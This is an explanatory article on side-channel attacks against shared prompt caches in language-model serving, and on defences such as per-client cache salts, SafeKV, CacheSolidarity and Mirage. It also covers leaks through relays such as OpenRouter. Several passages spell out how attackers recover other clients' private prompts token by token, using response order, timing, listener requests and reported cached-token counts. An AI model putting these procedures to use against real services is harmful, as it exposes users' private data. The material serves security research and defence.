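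The first fillers occupy the running batch, so everything behind them waits. Once they have run, "Imagine you are %" is in the cache, and the remaining fillers match four tokens. "Imagine you are an" also matches four, because the victim's prompt is in the cache. The requests ending in "a" and "the" match only three. Requests with equal matches keep their order of arrival, so "an" comes back before the last group of fillers, and the wrong candidates come back after that group. If every candidate is wrong, they all come back after the fillers. The attacker adds "an" to the recovered text and repeats the procedure for the next token.

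The victim's prompt may be dropped from memory before the attacker has finished. To check, PromptPeek resends one of its own earlier wrong guesses, such as "Imagine you were". That entry is newer than the victim's, so if it is gone, the victim's is probably gone too. The attacker can then fill the memory with long, unrelated requests to force old entries out, wait for new prompts to arrive, and start again with more free space.

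### What PromptPeek recovered

Wu and colleagues ran Llama2-13B on one 80 GB GPU and drew the victims' prompts from public collections, including fill-in templates from a prompt marketplace, prompts that give the model a role, and plain instructions. They tested attackers with three levels of prior knowledge. In the table, success means recovering all or part of the target. The separate figures for complete recovery are in the order fill-in, role, instruction.

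| Attacker knows | Attacker wants | Average success | Complete recovery | Guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the prompt | The whole prompt | 95% | 31%, 78%, 90% | 126 to 212 |
| The template | What the user filled in | 99% | 94%, 99%, over 99% | 50 to 132 |
| The user's input and the answer | The hidden template | 98% | Just over half, 98%, over 99% | 18 to 59 |

The 95% figure for unknown prompts therefore makes the attack look more successful than it is. Of 180 fill-in prompts, PromptPeek recovered 56 completely, 102 partly and 22 not at all. Marketplace prompts contain emojis, typos and odd layouts that a language model predicts badly. Partial recovery can still do harm. The attack recovered a monthly income of $4,000 and a list of household expenses from one long budgeting prompt before it stopped.

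Clients are most at risk when the attacker knows the prompt template, because nearly every token recovered is then private. One template had fields for a user's gender, age, weight and height. PromptPeek recovered all four ("male", "35", "90kg" and "5 feet 9 inches") with 60 requests.

That figure includes guesses but not fillers. Each group of fillers has to be larger than the maximum batch, which was 16 in these experiments, and the tests that counted guesses sent them one at a time. Two groups of at least 17 around each guess would add more than 2,000 requests to the 60. At 20 requests a minute, the limit in OpenAI's example, the guesses alone would take three minutes, but with fillers they would take an hour and three-quarters. Sending many guesses between the same two groups reduces the number of fillers but adds some unnecessary guesses.

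A few rare words account for most of the guesses. When the attacker knew the template or the input, more than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with some. In another case, the attacker knew that a sentence to translate would follow, but gave up after 1,200 guesses at the first token because the sentence was in Turkish. The attack recovers tokens from left to right, so the attacker cannot recover anything after a token they fail to guess.

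Traffic and memory also limit the attack. Wu and colleagues simulated users who each sent 40 requests every three hours. The length of the recovered text hardly changed up to 200 users, but fell beyond that as new prompts pushed the target out of the cache. With 200 users, the recovered text also got shorter when they gave the GPU less than 70 GB of memory. Two hundred such users together send less than one request a second. A DeepSeek machine in early 2025 was working on about 700 answers at once, so a busy commercial replica might clear the target far sooner.

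However, newer designs can make the attack easier. Llama3-8B stores fewer keys and values per token than Llama2-13B, and PromptPeek fully recovered all 153 role prompts from it at every level of attacker knowledge. Some providers also move cached text from the GPU to ordinary memory or disk, where it lasts longer.

Wu and colleagues conclude that such an attack works only if cached text persists, clients can detect cache hits, and the attacker can send many requests of their choosing. Those requests must also reach the replica that holds the victim's text. The researchers ran all their experiments on their own machine and left co-location in a public cloud for future work.

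### Attacks that use time, and better guesses

PromptPeek depends on longest-prefix-match scheduling. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed that requirement in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* by measuring time to first token (TTFT) directly. They record how long cache hits and misses take and choose a cut-off between them, then recover a prompt token by token. Between measurements, they send batches of irrelevant requests to clear the cache so that their own earlier guesses do not produce hits. The attack often targets a company whose system prompt, the hidden instructions at the start of every conversation, has commercial value.

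In local tests, Song and colleagues distinguished single-token hits from misses with 99% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. They recovered system prompts with 89.0% accuracy, using an average of 111.46 queries per token. Even this low false-alarm rate matters when each token has many wrong candidates. Over 100 wrong guesses, the chance of at least one false hit is 26%, and it would exceed 99% if the false-alarm rate were 5%. Once the attacker accepts a wrong token, no later guess matches, so the attacker has to notice the mistake and go back.

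Gu and colleagues tried to extract prompts from real APIs token by token and failed. They could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and repeated measurements risked hitting cache entries they had created themselves. They considered the attack by Song and colleagues unlikely to be a practical threat at the time, because it ran without network delay, relied on knowing what kind of prompt to expect and needed a way to clear the cache. They did not rule out future success, particularly against known templates. *KeyPooling* (2026) has since studied extraction beyond local machines, through a commercial relay to models whose weights are not public.

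*InputSnatch* (2024) extends timing attacks to vLLM's block-based cache and puts more effort into constructing plausible inputs. Song and colleagues report that it can recover blocks of 16 tokens, but only when the attacker already knows the surrounding template. The attacker needs the template because a cache hit requires every token in a block to match. *InputSnatch* also measured a timing difference between cache hits and misses in calls to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. This shows that the signal is detectable on a commercial API, but not that an attacker could use it to recover another client's prompt there.

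Minimum prompt lengths make such recovery even harder. Pennas and colleagues note that OpenAI caches only prompts longer than 1,024 tokens, so an attacker starting from nothing would have to guess a very long opening exactly before seeing the first hit. The minimum does not protect a client whose private details follow a long template that others can obtain.

Guessing has become more efficient since PromptPeek. In *OptiLeak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used the same ordering signal and also targeted SGLang, but trained a better model to guess the prompts. They assume that the attacker knows the victim's field, such as medicine or finance, and can find public questions from it. They first train a small model on those questions, then look for the tokens it still predicts badly. In "Patient presents skin rash", for instance, the model ranked "skin" 478th. They then train the model to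 prefer the right token to the wrong one it had confidently predicted.

With a three-billion-parameter guesser, the average number of requests per token on a set of financial questions fell from 240.81 to 19.29, a factor of 12.48. Ordinary training on financial text alone brought the average down to 20.81. The reduction was proportionally smaller on medical questions, from 41.99 to 21.60 on one set and from 628.50 to 208.72 on another. Larger guessers did no better overall, so the attacker needs little computing power.

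The effect is clearer when requests are limited to 1,000 per prompt. Under that limit, the untrained model recovered 2% of the financial questions and the trained model recovered 90%. On the harder medical set, success rose from 3% to 31%. A provider that based its request limits on the older request counts would therefore have set them too high for predictable text. But training on the wrong field makes the model worse at guessing. After training on finance, it needed 54% more requests on the harder medical set than it did with no training.

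It is uncertain how many real prompts contain something worth guessing. Pennas and colleagues ran software that flags personal information over four public collections and found some in 19 to 27% of prompts from conversations and in 76% of those from an instruction-training set. When they hid the flagged details, BERT, a small language model, recovered up to 52.5% of them, depending on the collection. Both results may overstate the danger. The examples of personal information include Barack Obama's visit to Berlin, which is no secret, and BERT normally uses the words on both sides of a gap, whereas an attacker working through a prompt cache knows only the words before it.

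## Separating the cache or hiding its hits

Every attack on a shared prompt cache depends on one client's request matching text that another client stored. A provider can prevent such matches by giving each client a separate cache, or it can keep one cache and try to stop clients from noticing the matches or learning much from them. Separate caches are simple and effective, but clients cannot reuse each other's cached text, so most of the recent research has focused on the second approach.

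### Separate caches

Separating caches doesn't require separate memory. The serving software only has to add a value, the cache salt, when it hashes the first block of a prompt:

h<sub>0</sub> = H(σ, tokens 0 to B − 1)

where σ is the salt. Because the hashes are chained, the salt changes all the later ones too. If the clinic and the law firm have different salts, the law firm can send the clinic's note word for word and still miss on the first block. Each client continues to hit its own earlier text.

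KVGov, the system described in *Governing the KV Cache*, computes the salt from the client's identity and a secret that only the provider knows. If the salt were computed without the secret, a client who could work out and submit another client's salt would share that client's cache again. vLLM accepts a salt with each request but adds none by default. Every layer that stores blocks must also use the salt. Sun and Xiao cite work on a shared storage layer whose keys left it out, which made hits visible again.

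Commercial providers differ in which users share a prompt cache. Pennas and colleagues report that OpenAI shares one within an organisation, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI within a subscription, Amazon Bedrock within an account and Google's Vertex AI within a project. Anthropic recently narrowed sharing from the organisation to the workspace, a subdivision of an organisation's account. Fireworks shared one cache among all users in the 2024 audit, but Sun and Xiao report that it now separates the cache by account and gives timing attacks as the reason. Under these rules the law firm cannot test for the clinic's note, although someone else at the clinic might be able to.

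Separate caches lose more reuse when different clients often send the same text. Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, found that the rate of reuse between users was 9%, 25% and 63% in three public collections of prompts. Separate caches lengthened TTFT by 2 to 9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8 to 39% on a 70-billion-parameter model. Paying organisations with their own system prompts may have less text in common than the users in these collections.

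The slowdown from separating the cache also grows steeply with load. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) simulated 64 clients whose prompts all had the same opening. At eight requests a second, TTFT was 88 milliseconds with separate caches and 86 with a shared one. At 16 requests a second, near the machine's capacity, it was 1,858 milliseconds with separate caches and 542 with a shared one, because separate caches made the machine prefill the same opening for every client and the queue grew.

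The loss of capacity follows from a simple ratio. Let *w* be the average work per request with a shared cache, *p* the work of prefilling the shared opening, and *h* the fraction of requests that would have found that opening in another client's cache. The shared cache can then serve

1 + *hp*/*w*

times as many requests. Yan and Zhang measured a ratio of about 1.6 in one test, so the extra prefill came to about 60% of the work that the machine did when clients shared. Separate caches also need more memory. At 800 KB per token, a 2,000-token opening takes up 1.6 GB, and the 12 GB pool in the earlier example would hold only seven copies.

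As a compromise, *Governing the KV Cache* proposes adding the salt to the chain only at the block where private text begins. Clients would share the blocks before that point but none after it. On one GPU, a 2,119-token prompt took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds when fully cached. If the first 2,000 tokens were a shared template, the prompt would take an estimated 41.2 milliseconds, which keeps 93% of the saving. This estimate is an extrapolation, because nobody has measured the scheme in operation. The provider would have to know where the private text starts, and a client could still find out whether anyone else uses a particular template.

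### Sharing text that seems harmless

SafeKV, a system by Chu and colleagues, tries to make that decision automatically. It marks each new block as private to the client that created it, then checks the block in the background. Rules detect obvious identifiers such as email addresses, a small language model checks text that the rules cannot classify, and a larger model handles the cases that are still unclear. SafeKV shares a block only after it passes these checks. It then monitors how clients reuse the block and makes it private again if the pattern looks like an attack.

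SafeKV's threat model allows the attacker to open any number of accounts, send requests in batches and measure the time to the first token and to each later one. Chu and colleagues report up to 2.66 times the throughput of fully separate caches. Pennas and colleagues, who developed a competing defence, wrote their own version of SafeKV because its code was not public. Their version protected about 97% of prompts in four public collections, but its classifiers missed private facts stated indirectly, such as "I pick up insulin weekly". A decision took about 6.5 milliseconds when the rules were enough, 1.8 seconds with the small model and 4.5 seconds with the large one, and other clients cannot reuse the text during that time.

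CacheSolidarity, the defence that Pennas and colleagues propose, tracks who reuses cached text and ignores what the text means. Each cache entry records its owner. Suppose the clinic sends a form with a patient's name, and a second client sends the same form with a different name. The second client hits the blocks that contain only the form, and CacheSolidarity flags the last of them. If the law firm then sends the form with a guess at the clinic patient's name, its hit ends at the flagged block whether or not the guess is right. The clinic can still reuse its whole prompt.

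Pennas and colleagues model an attacker who sees which blocks of its own request hit the cache. They prove that this attacker learns nothing about text in other clients' entries except in two cases. The first is when a secret is in the first block of a prompt, because no earlier block exists to carry a flag. The second is when the attacker guesses correctly before any other client has reused the opening, because CacheSolidarity sets the flag only after the first reuse.

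In its developers' tests, CacheSolidarity protected about 96% of prompts with private details. A language model guessed the details on the first attempt in 1.5 to 5% of prompts, depending on the collection. Reuse was up to 70% higher and latency up to 30% lower than with separate caches. The checks added 0.007 milliseconds per request. An optional component turns the protection off when traffic is heavy enough to hide the difference between hits and misses.

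Those percentages apply to an attacker who has to guess the text, but the company that tests for a rival's contract already has it. If that company is the first other client to send the text, the second exception applies and CacheSolidarity lets the hit through.

### Disguising a hit as a miss

Mirage leaves even sensitive text in the shared cache and changes only the timing of the answer. An attacker who wants to recover an unknown passage must try many continuations of the same opening, so Mirage keeps a score for each opening that the provider considers sensitive. Each new continuation adds one point, a repeat adds nothing, and the score decays by 0.5% a second. When the score rises above one point, Mirage starts to disguise the timing of the answers.

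Suppose the law firm tests two patient names in quick succession. The first test brings the score to one and gets its natural timing. The second brings it to two, so Mirage disguises the response. If the law firm then stops, the score takes

ln(1/2) / ln(0.995) ≈ 138 seconds

to fall back to one.

To disguise a response, Mirage estimates how long a miss of the same length would take under the current load, and chooses a target τ near the slow end of that range, at the 97th percentile plus a margin. If the first token is ready after *t*, the gateway delays every token of the answer by

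Δ = max(0, τ − *t*).

Mirage applies one delay to the whole answer, so the gaps between tokens stay the same. If it delayed only the first token, later tokens would pile up and arrive in a burst. When several disguised requests with the same sensitive opening are in progress at once, Mirage also releases their answers in random order, which blocks attacks like PromptPeek that use the order in which answers return.

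Yan and Zhang assume a client with one or more accounts who can clear the cache, send tests together and time every token of its own answers. They ran three published attacks against models with 1.8, 8 and 14 billion parameters. On the largest model, Song and colleagues' timing attack recovered 92.4% of its targets without a defence and 0.2% with Mirage. The success rate of the ordering attack from *OptiLeak* fell from 68.8% to zero. On public text, median time to first token with Mirage stayed within 1.5% of the undefended system's. A sensitive request to the 8-billion-parameter model took 150 milliseconds normally and 418 milliseconds during an attack.

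The disguise can also delay honest clients. When Yan and Zhang kept one score for all users of an opening, varied but innocent requests triggered the disguise, and Mirage delayed 93% of them, from 25 to 87 milliseconds. Keeping a separate score for each logged-in user removed these delays in a simulation. But each account can then make one test without delay, so an attacker with ten ordinary accounts could apparently make ten.

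Mirage comes with a proof that limits what the attacker can recover. For a secret that carries H bits of information, the number of tests *k* needed to recover it without error is at least

*k* ≥ N + (H − N)/δ

where N is the number of undisguised tests, each counted as revealing at most one bit, and δ bounds the attacker's advantage from a disguised one. If the secret is equally likely to be any of about a million values, H is 20. With N = 1 and δ = 0.06, the attacker needs at least 318 tests.

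The value 0.06 is Yan and Zhang's estimate, based on how well one classifier separated disguised hits from real misses. A better classifier would raise δ and lower the bound. On the 14-billion-parameter model, classifiers that used other timing features scored up to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.53 for the classifier behind the estimate.

The bound also applies to recovering an unknown secret. Someone who already has the text needs only one test to check whether it is cached, and by default Mirage doesn't disguise the first test. A provider can set Mirage to disguise every sensitive request, but this increases the time for an ordinary first visit from 150 to 417 milliseconds.

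### Other requests reveal the saved time

These defences focus on what the attacker can learn from the test request itself. Sun and Xiao studied how the computing time saved by a hit affects other requests. Most serving software divides work into steps, takes waiting requests in order of arrival and never idles while work is waiting. When the law firm's test hits the cache, the machine skips part of its prefill, so the next request and every request behind it start earlier by the same amount.

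They measured this with an eight-billion-parameter model on one otherwise idle GPU running vLLM. When a test hit 1,024 cached tokens, each of the 16 requests waiting behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Because every request got the full saving, 69 milliseconds of skipped work shortened their combined waiting time by more than a second.

An attacker can therefore send its own requests, which Sun and Xiao call listeners, behind the test request and time those. Each listener contains fresh random text, so it never hits the cache, and asks for one token of output. Disguising the answer to the test request is useless because the attacker can ignore that answer.

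On an idle machine, an attacker can test whether a text is in the cache with four requests. Suppose the software processes 2,048 prompt tokens per step and the text is 1,024 tokens long. The attacker first sends a request long enough to fill two steps, which gives the other three time to queue up. The second request is the test, made of the text plus 48 random tokens. The third is a listener of 2,000 tokens, and the fourth is a listener of 2,048 tokens that fills the following step. If the text is in the cache, the machine processes only 48 + 2,000 = 2,048 tokens for the test and the first listener, so both fit in one step. If it is not, the total is 3,072 and the first listener has to wait for another step.

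In the first case, the listener's token arrived about 153 milliseconds after the first request's token. In the second, it arrived just over 300 milliseconds after. The attacker's advantage was at least 0.985. The method also worked for a hit on a single 16-token block, because a few extra tokens are enough to push the listener into the next step. For a hit that small, the test's own TTFT gave an advantage of only 0.07.

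### Reading hits on a busy machine

On a busy machine, other clients' requests take up part of each step, so the attacker can no longer tell a hit from a miss by absolute times. The attacker instead sends a longer series of short listener requests before and after the test. Tokens for listeners that finish in the same step arrive together, so the attacker can see where each step ends. A miss adds work between the two groups and moves the next boundary. Queueing delays all the listeners but does not change this pattern.

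The method works best when no other request enters the queue during the measurement. For a 1,024-token text, the attacker sends 51 requests in this period at a rate of 655 a second, which takes 50/655 seconds, or about 76 milliseconds. Another 22 milliseconds cover the time a burst takes to enter the service even when the attacker sends it all at once. The window is therefore 98 milliseconds long. If other requests arrive at random at an average of 2.27 a second, about half of the machine's capacity in this test, the window stays clear with probability

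e<sup>−2.27 × 0.098</sup> ≈ e<sup>−0.22</sup> ≈ 0.80.

If every disturbed window could mislead the attacker completely, the guaranteed advantage would be 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.6, minus an allowance for other errors. Sun and Xiao measured a much higher advantage, at least 0.98, for texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens when they replayed a published record of traffic to Microsoft's Azure at up to half of capacity. Most intruding requests do not mislead the attacker, because they do so only if their length falls in a certain range. For a 1,024-token text, the main range is 496 to 1,520 tokens. In an analysis after the experiments, 24 of 44 intrusions in the harmful range led to a wrong reading, compared with 3 of 180 outside it.

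At up to half of capacity, the method wrongly reported a text as cached in only 1 of 782 trials, though the true rate could be somewhat higher. If one candidate in 1,000 is in the cache, Sun and Xiao can guarantee only that a positive answer is right at least 14% of the time.

The attack gets harder with several replicas, larger machines and heavy use of memory. The table gives the attacker's advantage when other clients use a quarter or half of capacity. "Matching" means the router sends a request to the replica that already holds the request's opening, and "in turn" means it sends requests to each replica in turn, ignoring the cache.

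| Setup | Length of text (tokens) | Quarter load | Half load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two replicas, matching | 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Four replicas, matching | 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Four replicas, in turn, one test | 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Four replicas, in turn, a test on each | 1,024 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| One H100 GPU | 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 70-billion-parameter model on two GPUs | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

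A router that ignores the cache protects the victim mainly by making hits rare, so honest clients' savings from the cache fall by the same share. The figure for the large model, however, is low because the attacker's own long requests overloaded the machine and often pushed the victim's text out of memory before the test reached it.

Step size also affects the attack. On a GPU where vLLM processes 8,192 tokens per step, the attack's advantage on 1,024-token texts was at most 0.45. Sun and Xiao did not attack a commercial service, so the step sizes, routing and memory use that would decide the result there are unknown. They also tested only for known texts.

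### How the defences hold up

Separate caches prevent this attack. The law firm's copy of the clinic's note never hits the clinic's cache, so requests queued behind it don't finish any sooner. The listeners may still reveal that the machine is busy, but not which text made it busy.

Random delays need to be surprisingly long. KVGov's simulation added noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds to each response, which looks large next to its assumed gap of 45 milliseconds between a hit and a miss. But an attacker can average over many listeners. With *k* listeners on each side of the test, a shift of *s* and noise of σ, comparing the two averages gives an advantage of at least

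2Φ(*s* / (2√(2σ²/*k*))) − 1

if the machine's own variation is negligible. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a shift of 69 milliseconds and σ = 20, one listener on each side gives 0.78 and eight give more than 0.999. When Sun and Xiao added this noise to their recordings, the advantage stayed above 0.98 for hits of 1,024 tokens or more.

Reducing the advantage to 0.1 required adding a random delay to every response that averaged 9 to 16 times the shift. For the 69-millisecond shift, that is about 0.6 to 1.1 seconds. With separate caches, recomputing the text would have added 69 milliseconds, and only to the request that needed it.

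Selective sharing limits which texts the attacker can test for, but a harmless text can still reveal something private about the person who used it. Sun and Xiao set up a question-answering program that looks up passages in 48 Wikipedia articles and puts them into the prompt. Nothing in those passages would lead a classifier to mark them private. An attacker who knew when the victim asked a question could tell which of four passages the program had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle machine and 85% at half capacity, compared with 25% for guessing. If the passages described illnesses, the choice of passage would reveal what the victim was asking about.

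CacheSolidarity allows the first reuse by another client, and the listeners detected that reuse with an advantage of about 0.98. Its flags also leak information. Another client's request determines where a flag is placed, and the flag determines how much of a later test hits the cache, so the attacker can use the length of the hit to learn about that request. This second attack had an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. Sun and Xiao ran the published code with a one-line correction because the original left old flags on blocks reused for other text.

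They did not test Mirage, and its proof does not cover requests queued behind the hit. Yan and Zhang define the attacker's observation as the delay before the tested request's first token and the gaps between its later tokens. The shuffling applies only to disguised requests with the same sensitive opening, which listeners made of random text lack. Their argument about capacity also assumes that the machine never idles while work waits. Mirage serves more requests than separate caches because the time saved by a hit goes to other requests, where listeners can measure it.

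Sun and Xiao's results for a more general defence suggest that Mirage would not stop an attack that uses listeners. They assumed that the test request looked exactly like a miss, which is more than Mirage achieves, and left the scheduling unchanged. The listeners still gave the attacker an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang. Mirage could delay the listeners as well, but it releases any answer that is already past its target time as soon as it is ready, so a listener that had waited long enough in the queue would still show the shift.

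### What sharing can gain without a leak

The failures have a common cause, which Sun and Xiao state as a theorem. If a client benefits from text that others have cached, the benefit must appear in something the client receives, such as a faster answer or a smaller bill. An attacker could observe the same thing, so reducing what a service leaks also reduces what its clients can gain from each other's text.

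Suppose *k* other accounts have sent a text *x*, and the service limits the attacker's advantage in testing for any one text to ε. We can treat one of those accounts as the victim and the client who hopes to benefit from sharing *x* as the attacker. By the definition of ε, replacing *x* with random tokens in that account's requests changes what the client sees by at most ε in total variation distance. Doing the same for the other accounts, one at a time, brings the total change to at most *k*ε. No other account has then sent *x*, so the client can gain nothing from sharing it.

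If R is the range of possible values of some benefit, the client's average gain from other accounts' copies of *x* is therefore at most

R × *k* × ε.

If a timeout caps response times at one second, R is one second. The client then gains nothing at ε = 0 and, with three other accounts and ε = 0.01, at most 30 milliseconds on average, less than half of what a 1,024-token hit saved in the experiment.

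The bound is loose for popular text. With 100 other accounts and ε = 0.01, *k*ε reaches 1 and the theorem no longer limits the gain. A scheme could therefore, in principle, share text that many accounts already use. One scheme shares a text only after a secret, randomly chosen number of accounts have sent it. Sun and Xiao point out that an attacker can send the text from enough of its own accounts to make it shared, then wait for the victim to use it. If the attacker knows when to expect the victim's request, listeners queued behind it can reveal the hit.

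The theorem holds no matter how the provider uses its knowledge of who owns which account. It covers clients within the rate limits that the definition of isolation sets for attackers. Nobody has settled whether a provider could give the benefit to larger customers while hiding it from everyone else. The other accounts must meet that definition's conditions for victims, such as answers of fixed length. Sun and Xiao also exclude mixture-of-experts models from their theorems because their step times can depend on the text. Their attack still worked on one such model, with an advantage of at least 0.948 at up to half of capacity.

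A provider can still save computation by sharing a cache, even if clients see no speedup from the sharing. Sun and Xiao describe a machine that runs alongside a simulated scheduler in which no client gets a cache hit on another client's text. The real machine skips the cached work but holds each answer until the time it would have been ready in the simulation. This leaks nothing on a single replica if timing is exact and answers do not depend on the other requests in a batch. Clients get the same speed as with separate caches, and the provider gets idle GPU time, which may save electricity.

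The provider does not know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, so the simulation has to add a pause as a margin on every step that might contain a hit. On a machine fully occupied with prefill, these pauses would cancel the time saved by one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds, depending on how well the provider can predict step times. The pauses continue even if no hit occurs.

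Sun and Xiao therefore recommend using a separate salt for each trust domain and offering any wider sharing as an explicit option, with the leak disclosed. They also want the serving software to accept the salt from whichever layer can identify the boundaries between trust domains.

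## Resellers and applications that put many clients under one account

A provider that gives every account a separate prompt cache still treats everyone behind one account as a single client. Suppose the clinic and the law firm both buy access to a model through a relay, where each has its own login, key and bill. The relay forwards both customers' requests with a single credential, so the provider lets them share cached text. The law firm can then test whether the clinic's note is cached, just as it could if all the provider's accounts shared one cache.

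Applications can create the same problem. If a company sells a note-writing assistant to fifty clinics and calls the model with one key, the clinics share a cache unless the company separates them. Sun and Xiao therefore list applications, along with relays and resellers, as cases where isolation by account is too coarse.

OpenRouter, a large relay, reports more than 200 trillion tokens a month and 10 million users. *KeyPooling* cites an estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's language-model tokens. Other relays run open-source gateway software such as LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *multi tenant architecture*, a "virtual key" authenticates each request and ties it to a customer for spend tracking, but this key is for the gateway, not the provider. Willison (2026) describes less reputable resellers who pool API keys from various sources, sometimes by abusing free trials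 or using stolen credit cards.

### Sharing through OpenRouter

Fahey tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025, using his own accounts for both victim and attacker. He reached each provider directly, through OpenRouter with OpenRouter's own credentials (the default), and through OpenRouter with each customer's own provider key. Like Gu and colleagues, he compared the timing of 250 cache hits and 250 misses on long prompts of random letters. He also read the number of cached tokens the API reported.

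| Provider | Direct, two accounts | OpenRouter's credentials | Customers' own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Cached tokens in every test that reported a count | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Hits 42 milliseconds faster on average (p ≈ 4 × 10<sup>−15</sup>) | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Cached tokens in 4.8% of tests | No sharing found |

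Thousands of random letters cannot match by chance, so even OpenAI's 4.8% rate, about 12 tests in 250, shows some sharing. The rate may be low because OpenAI spreads requests over machines with separate caches, or because OpenRouter uses several OpenAI credentials. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

Fahey sees the responsibility as shared. The providers isolated organisations from each other as they had promised, and a relay may not know how each provider's cache works. Either side might not notice the leak unless it tested for it.

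### Where a customer's identity gets lost

Customers who supply their own keys may also get different capacity and routing, so Fahey's comparison shows that the leak exists but doesn't isolate its cause. *KeyPooling* looked for the exact step at which a relay stops distinguishing its customers. It traced the customer's identity in the gateway's source code through the choice of credential, the translation into the provider's format, any retries and any second relay. It next recorded the requests that left the gateway, then changed one element, such as the credential, while keeping the prompt, the model and the order of requests the same.

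Whether customers share a cache depends on the identity still attached to their requests when the provider looks up cached text and when it stores new text. Any earlier step can erase that identity. Sub2API, an open-source gateway, created a separate cache key for each customer when it forwarded requests to Grok models, and the researchers found no cache sharing between customers on that path. On its general path for OpenAI-style requests, it passed on whatever cache key the customer supplied, and two customers with the same key shared a cache. In another experiment, one relay sent its requests through a second, and customers again shared a cache when the second relay overwrote the customer identity that the first had attached.

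### The four-request test

To find out whether two customers share a cache, the researchers create a long random text P and an unrelated random text P′. They send four requests and read the number of cached tokens in each response. In the table, *h* stands for any number above zero.

| Request | Shared cache | Separate caches | Reason for the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clinic sends P | 0 | 0 | Stores P and confirms that it was new |
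| 2. Law firm sends P | *h* | 0 | Tests whether the law firm can hit the clinic's text |
| 3. Clinic sends P again | *h* | *h* | Confirms that P can be cached and that hits are visible |
| 4. Law firm sends P′ | 0 | 0 | Rules out hits on text that every request contains |

A positive result is [0, *h*, *h*, 0], and a negative one is [0, 0, *h*, 0]. If the third count is zero, the test is inconclusive, because the provider may not have cached P. Network delay doesn't affect the result, since the test doesn't use timing.

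A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one because the law firm's request, the second in the sequence, can itself store P. If the clinic's first request left no cache entry, its repeat could hit the law firm's copy, and two customers with a shared cache would still produce [0, 0, *h*, 0].

The researchers tested five open-source gateways: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. By default, none ties a customer to a particular provider credential. They choose credentials by criteria such as model, group or route, and three choose again for every request. If the operator of one of these three buys more credentials, each customer's text spreads over more caches. When the researchers put two customers on one credential, all five gateways gave a positive result with both OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI counts were [0, 1408, 1408, 0] every time.

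An operator can configure any of the five to reserve a credential for one customer, but must set this up for each customer and prevent retries from using someone else's credential. Exposure also depends on the provider. Anthropic caches only requests that ask for it, and no valid test of Google's automatic Gemini cache found one customer's request reading an entry created by another's.

The researchers chose their OpenRouter sample before seeing any results. It contained the 28 closed chat models that appeared in the daily top 50 by token volume between 26 July and 1 August 2026. Twelve of these model labels had at least one route on which one account could read another's cached text. One label tested negative, 11 were inconclusive and four went untested. The 12 positive labels carried 33.7% of the sample's token volume, or 7.1% of all OpenRouter's tokens.

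The tests covered 80.5% of the sample's volume, including the 11 inconclusive labels. The 33.7% figure includes a label's full volume even if only one route leaked to one pair of accounts, so it does not measure exposed traffic. On one route, the researchers repeated Fahey's comparison and found sharing in all five trials with OpenRouter's credentials and in none of the five trials with customers' own keys.

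Fahey first contacted OpenRouter on 14 November 2025 and sent a draft of his paper in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to his code, but did not answer his invitation to the repository. *KeyPooling* reports no response from OpenRouter or the gateway projects. OpenRouter's guide, *prompt caching*, explains how the company keeps a customer's requests at one provider to get more cache hits, but does not mention separating customers in the provider's cache. OpenRouter does send one provider, Z.AI, a key derived from the customer's account. The guide gives higher hit rates as the reason, and it is unclear whether the key also separates customers.

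### Detecting a known text and recovering an unknown one

A positive test could confirm, for example, that a leaked system prompt is genuine and in use. It also nearly identifies the customer if only a few share the credential.

Minimum prompt lengths offer little protection to users of coding agents, because these agents start every request with long public instructions. *KeyPooling* examined 17 such openings from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. Each contained at least 1,559 tokens that an attacker could reproduce exactly, enough to pass OpenAI's minimum.

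The researchers also used a commercial relay to a Grok model to recover text they had planted. Their victim account sent about 960 known words followed by eight secret words, each chosen from four options, which allows 4<sup>8</sup> = 65,536 possible sequences, or 16 bits. For the first secret word, the guesses "genius", "picnic" and "kitchen" each returned a count of 1,126 cached tokens, while "bone" returned 1,127. The attacker added "bone" to the known text, moved on to the second word, and eventually identified all eight correctly.

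To rule out hits on their own earlier guesses, the researchers sent the same guesses with a second opening that the victim had never used, and compared the counts. When they repeated the whole sequence without the victim's text, the difference between right and wrong words disappeared. The attack took 128 requests, and the full experiment took 258, including the repeat and two requests to plant the text.

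Recovering an unknown text this way requires much more than detecting a known one. As with PromptPeek, the text must stay in the cache, requests must keep reaching that cache, the right token must be among the candidates at every position, and the attacker must be able to send enough requests. The attacker must also be able to tell the victim's text from entries left by earlier guesses, and the API must report the number of cached tokens precisely enough to show when one more token matches.

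Reporting varies even within one family of models. Of 11 Grok labels on one relay, one consistently showed single-token steps, and four showed them only when the text was already cached. Two showed blocks of 128 tokens, and the other four were irregular or gave incomplete results.

Coarse reporting does not always hide a correct guess. Suppose the attacker has confirmed L tokens and the API rounds the count down to a multiple of *g*. A correct next token, followed by *s* tokens that the attacker already knows, raises the reported count only if

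1 + *s* ≥ *g* − (L mod *g*).

With L = 1,500 and *g* = 128, the right-hand side is 36. If at least 35 tokens of standard text follow a patient's name in the clinic's form, an attacker can detect a correct one-token guess at the name. OpenAI's newer models match text only up to set breakpoints, which are at the ends of messages by default, so an attacker usually has to guess the rest of a message before seeing a hit.

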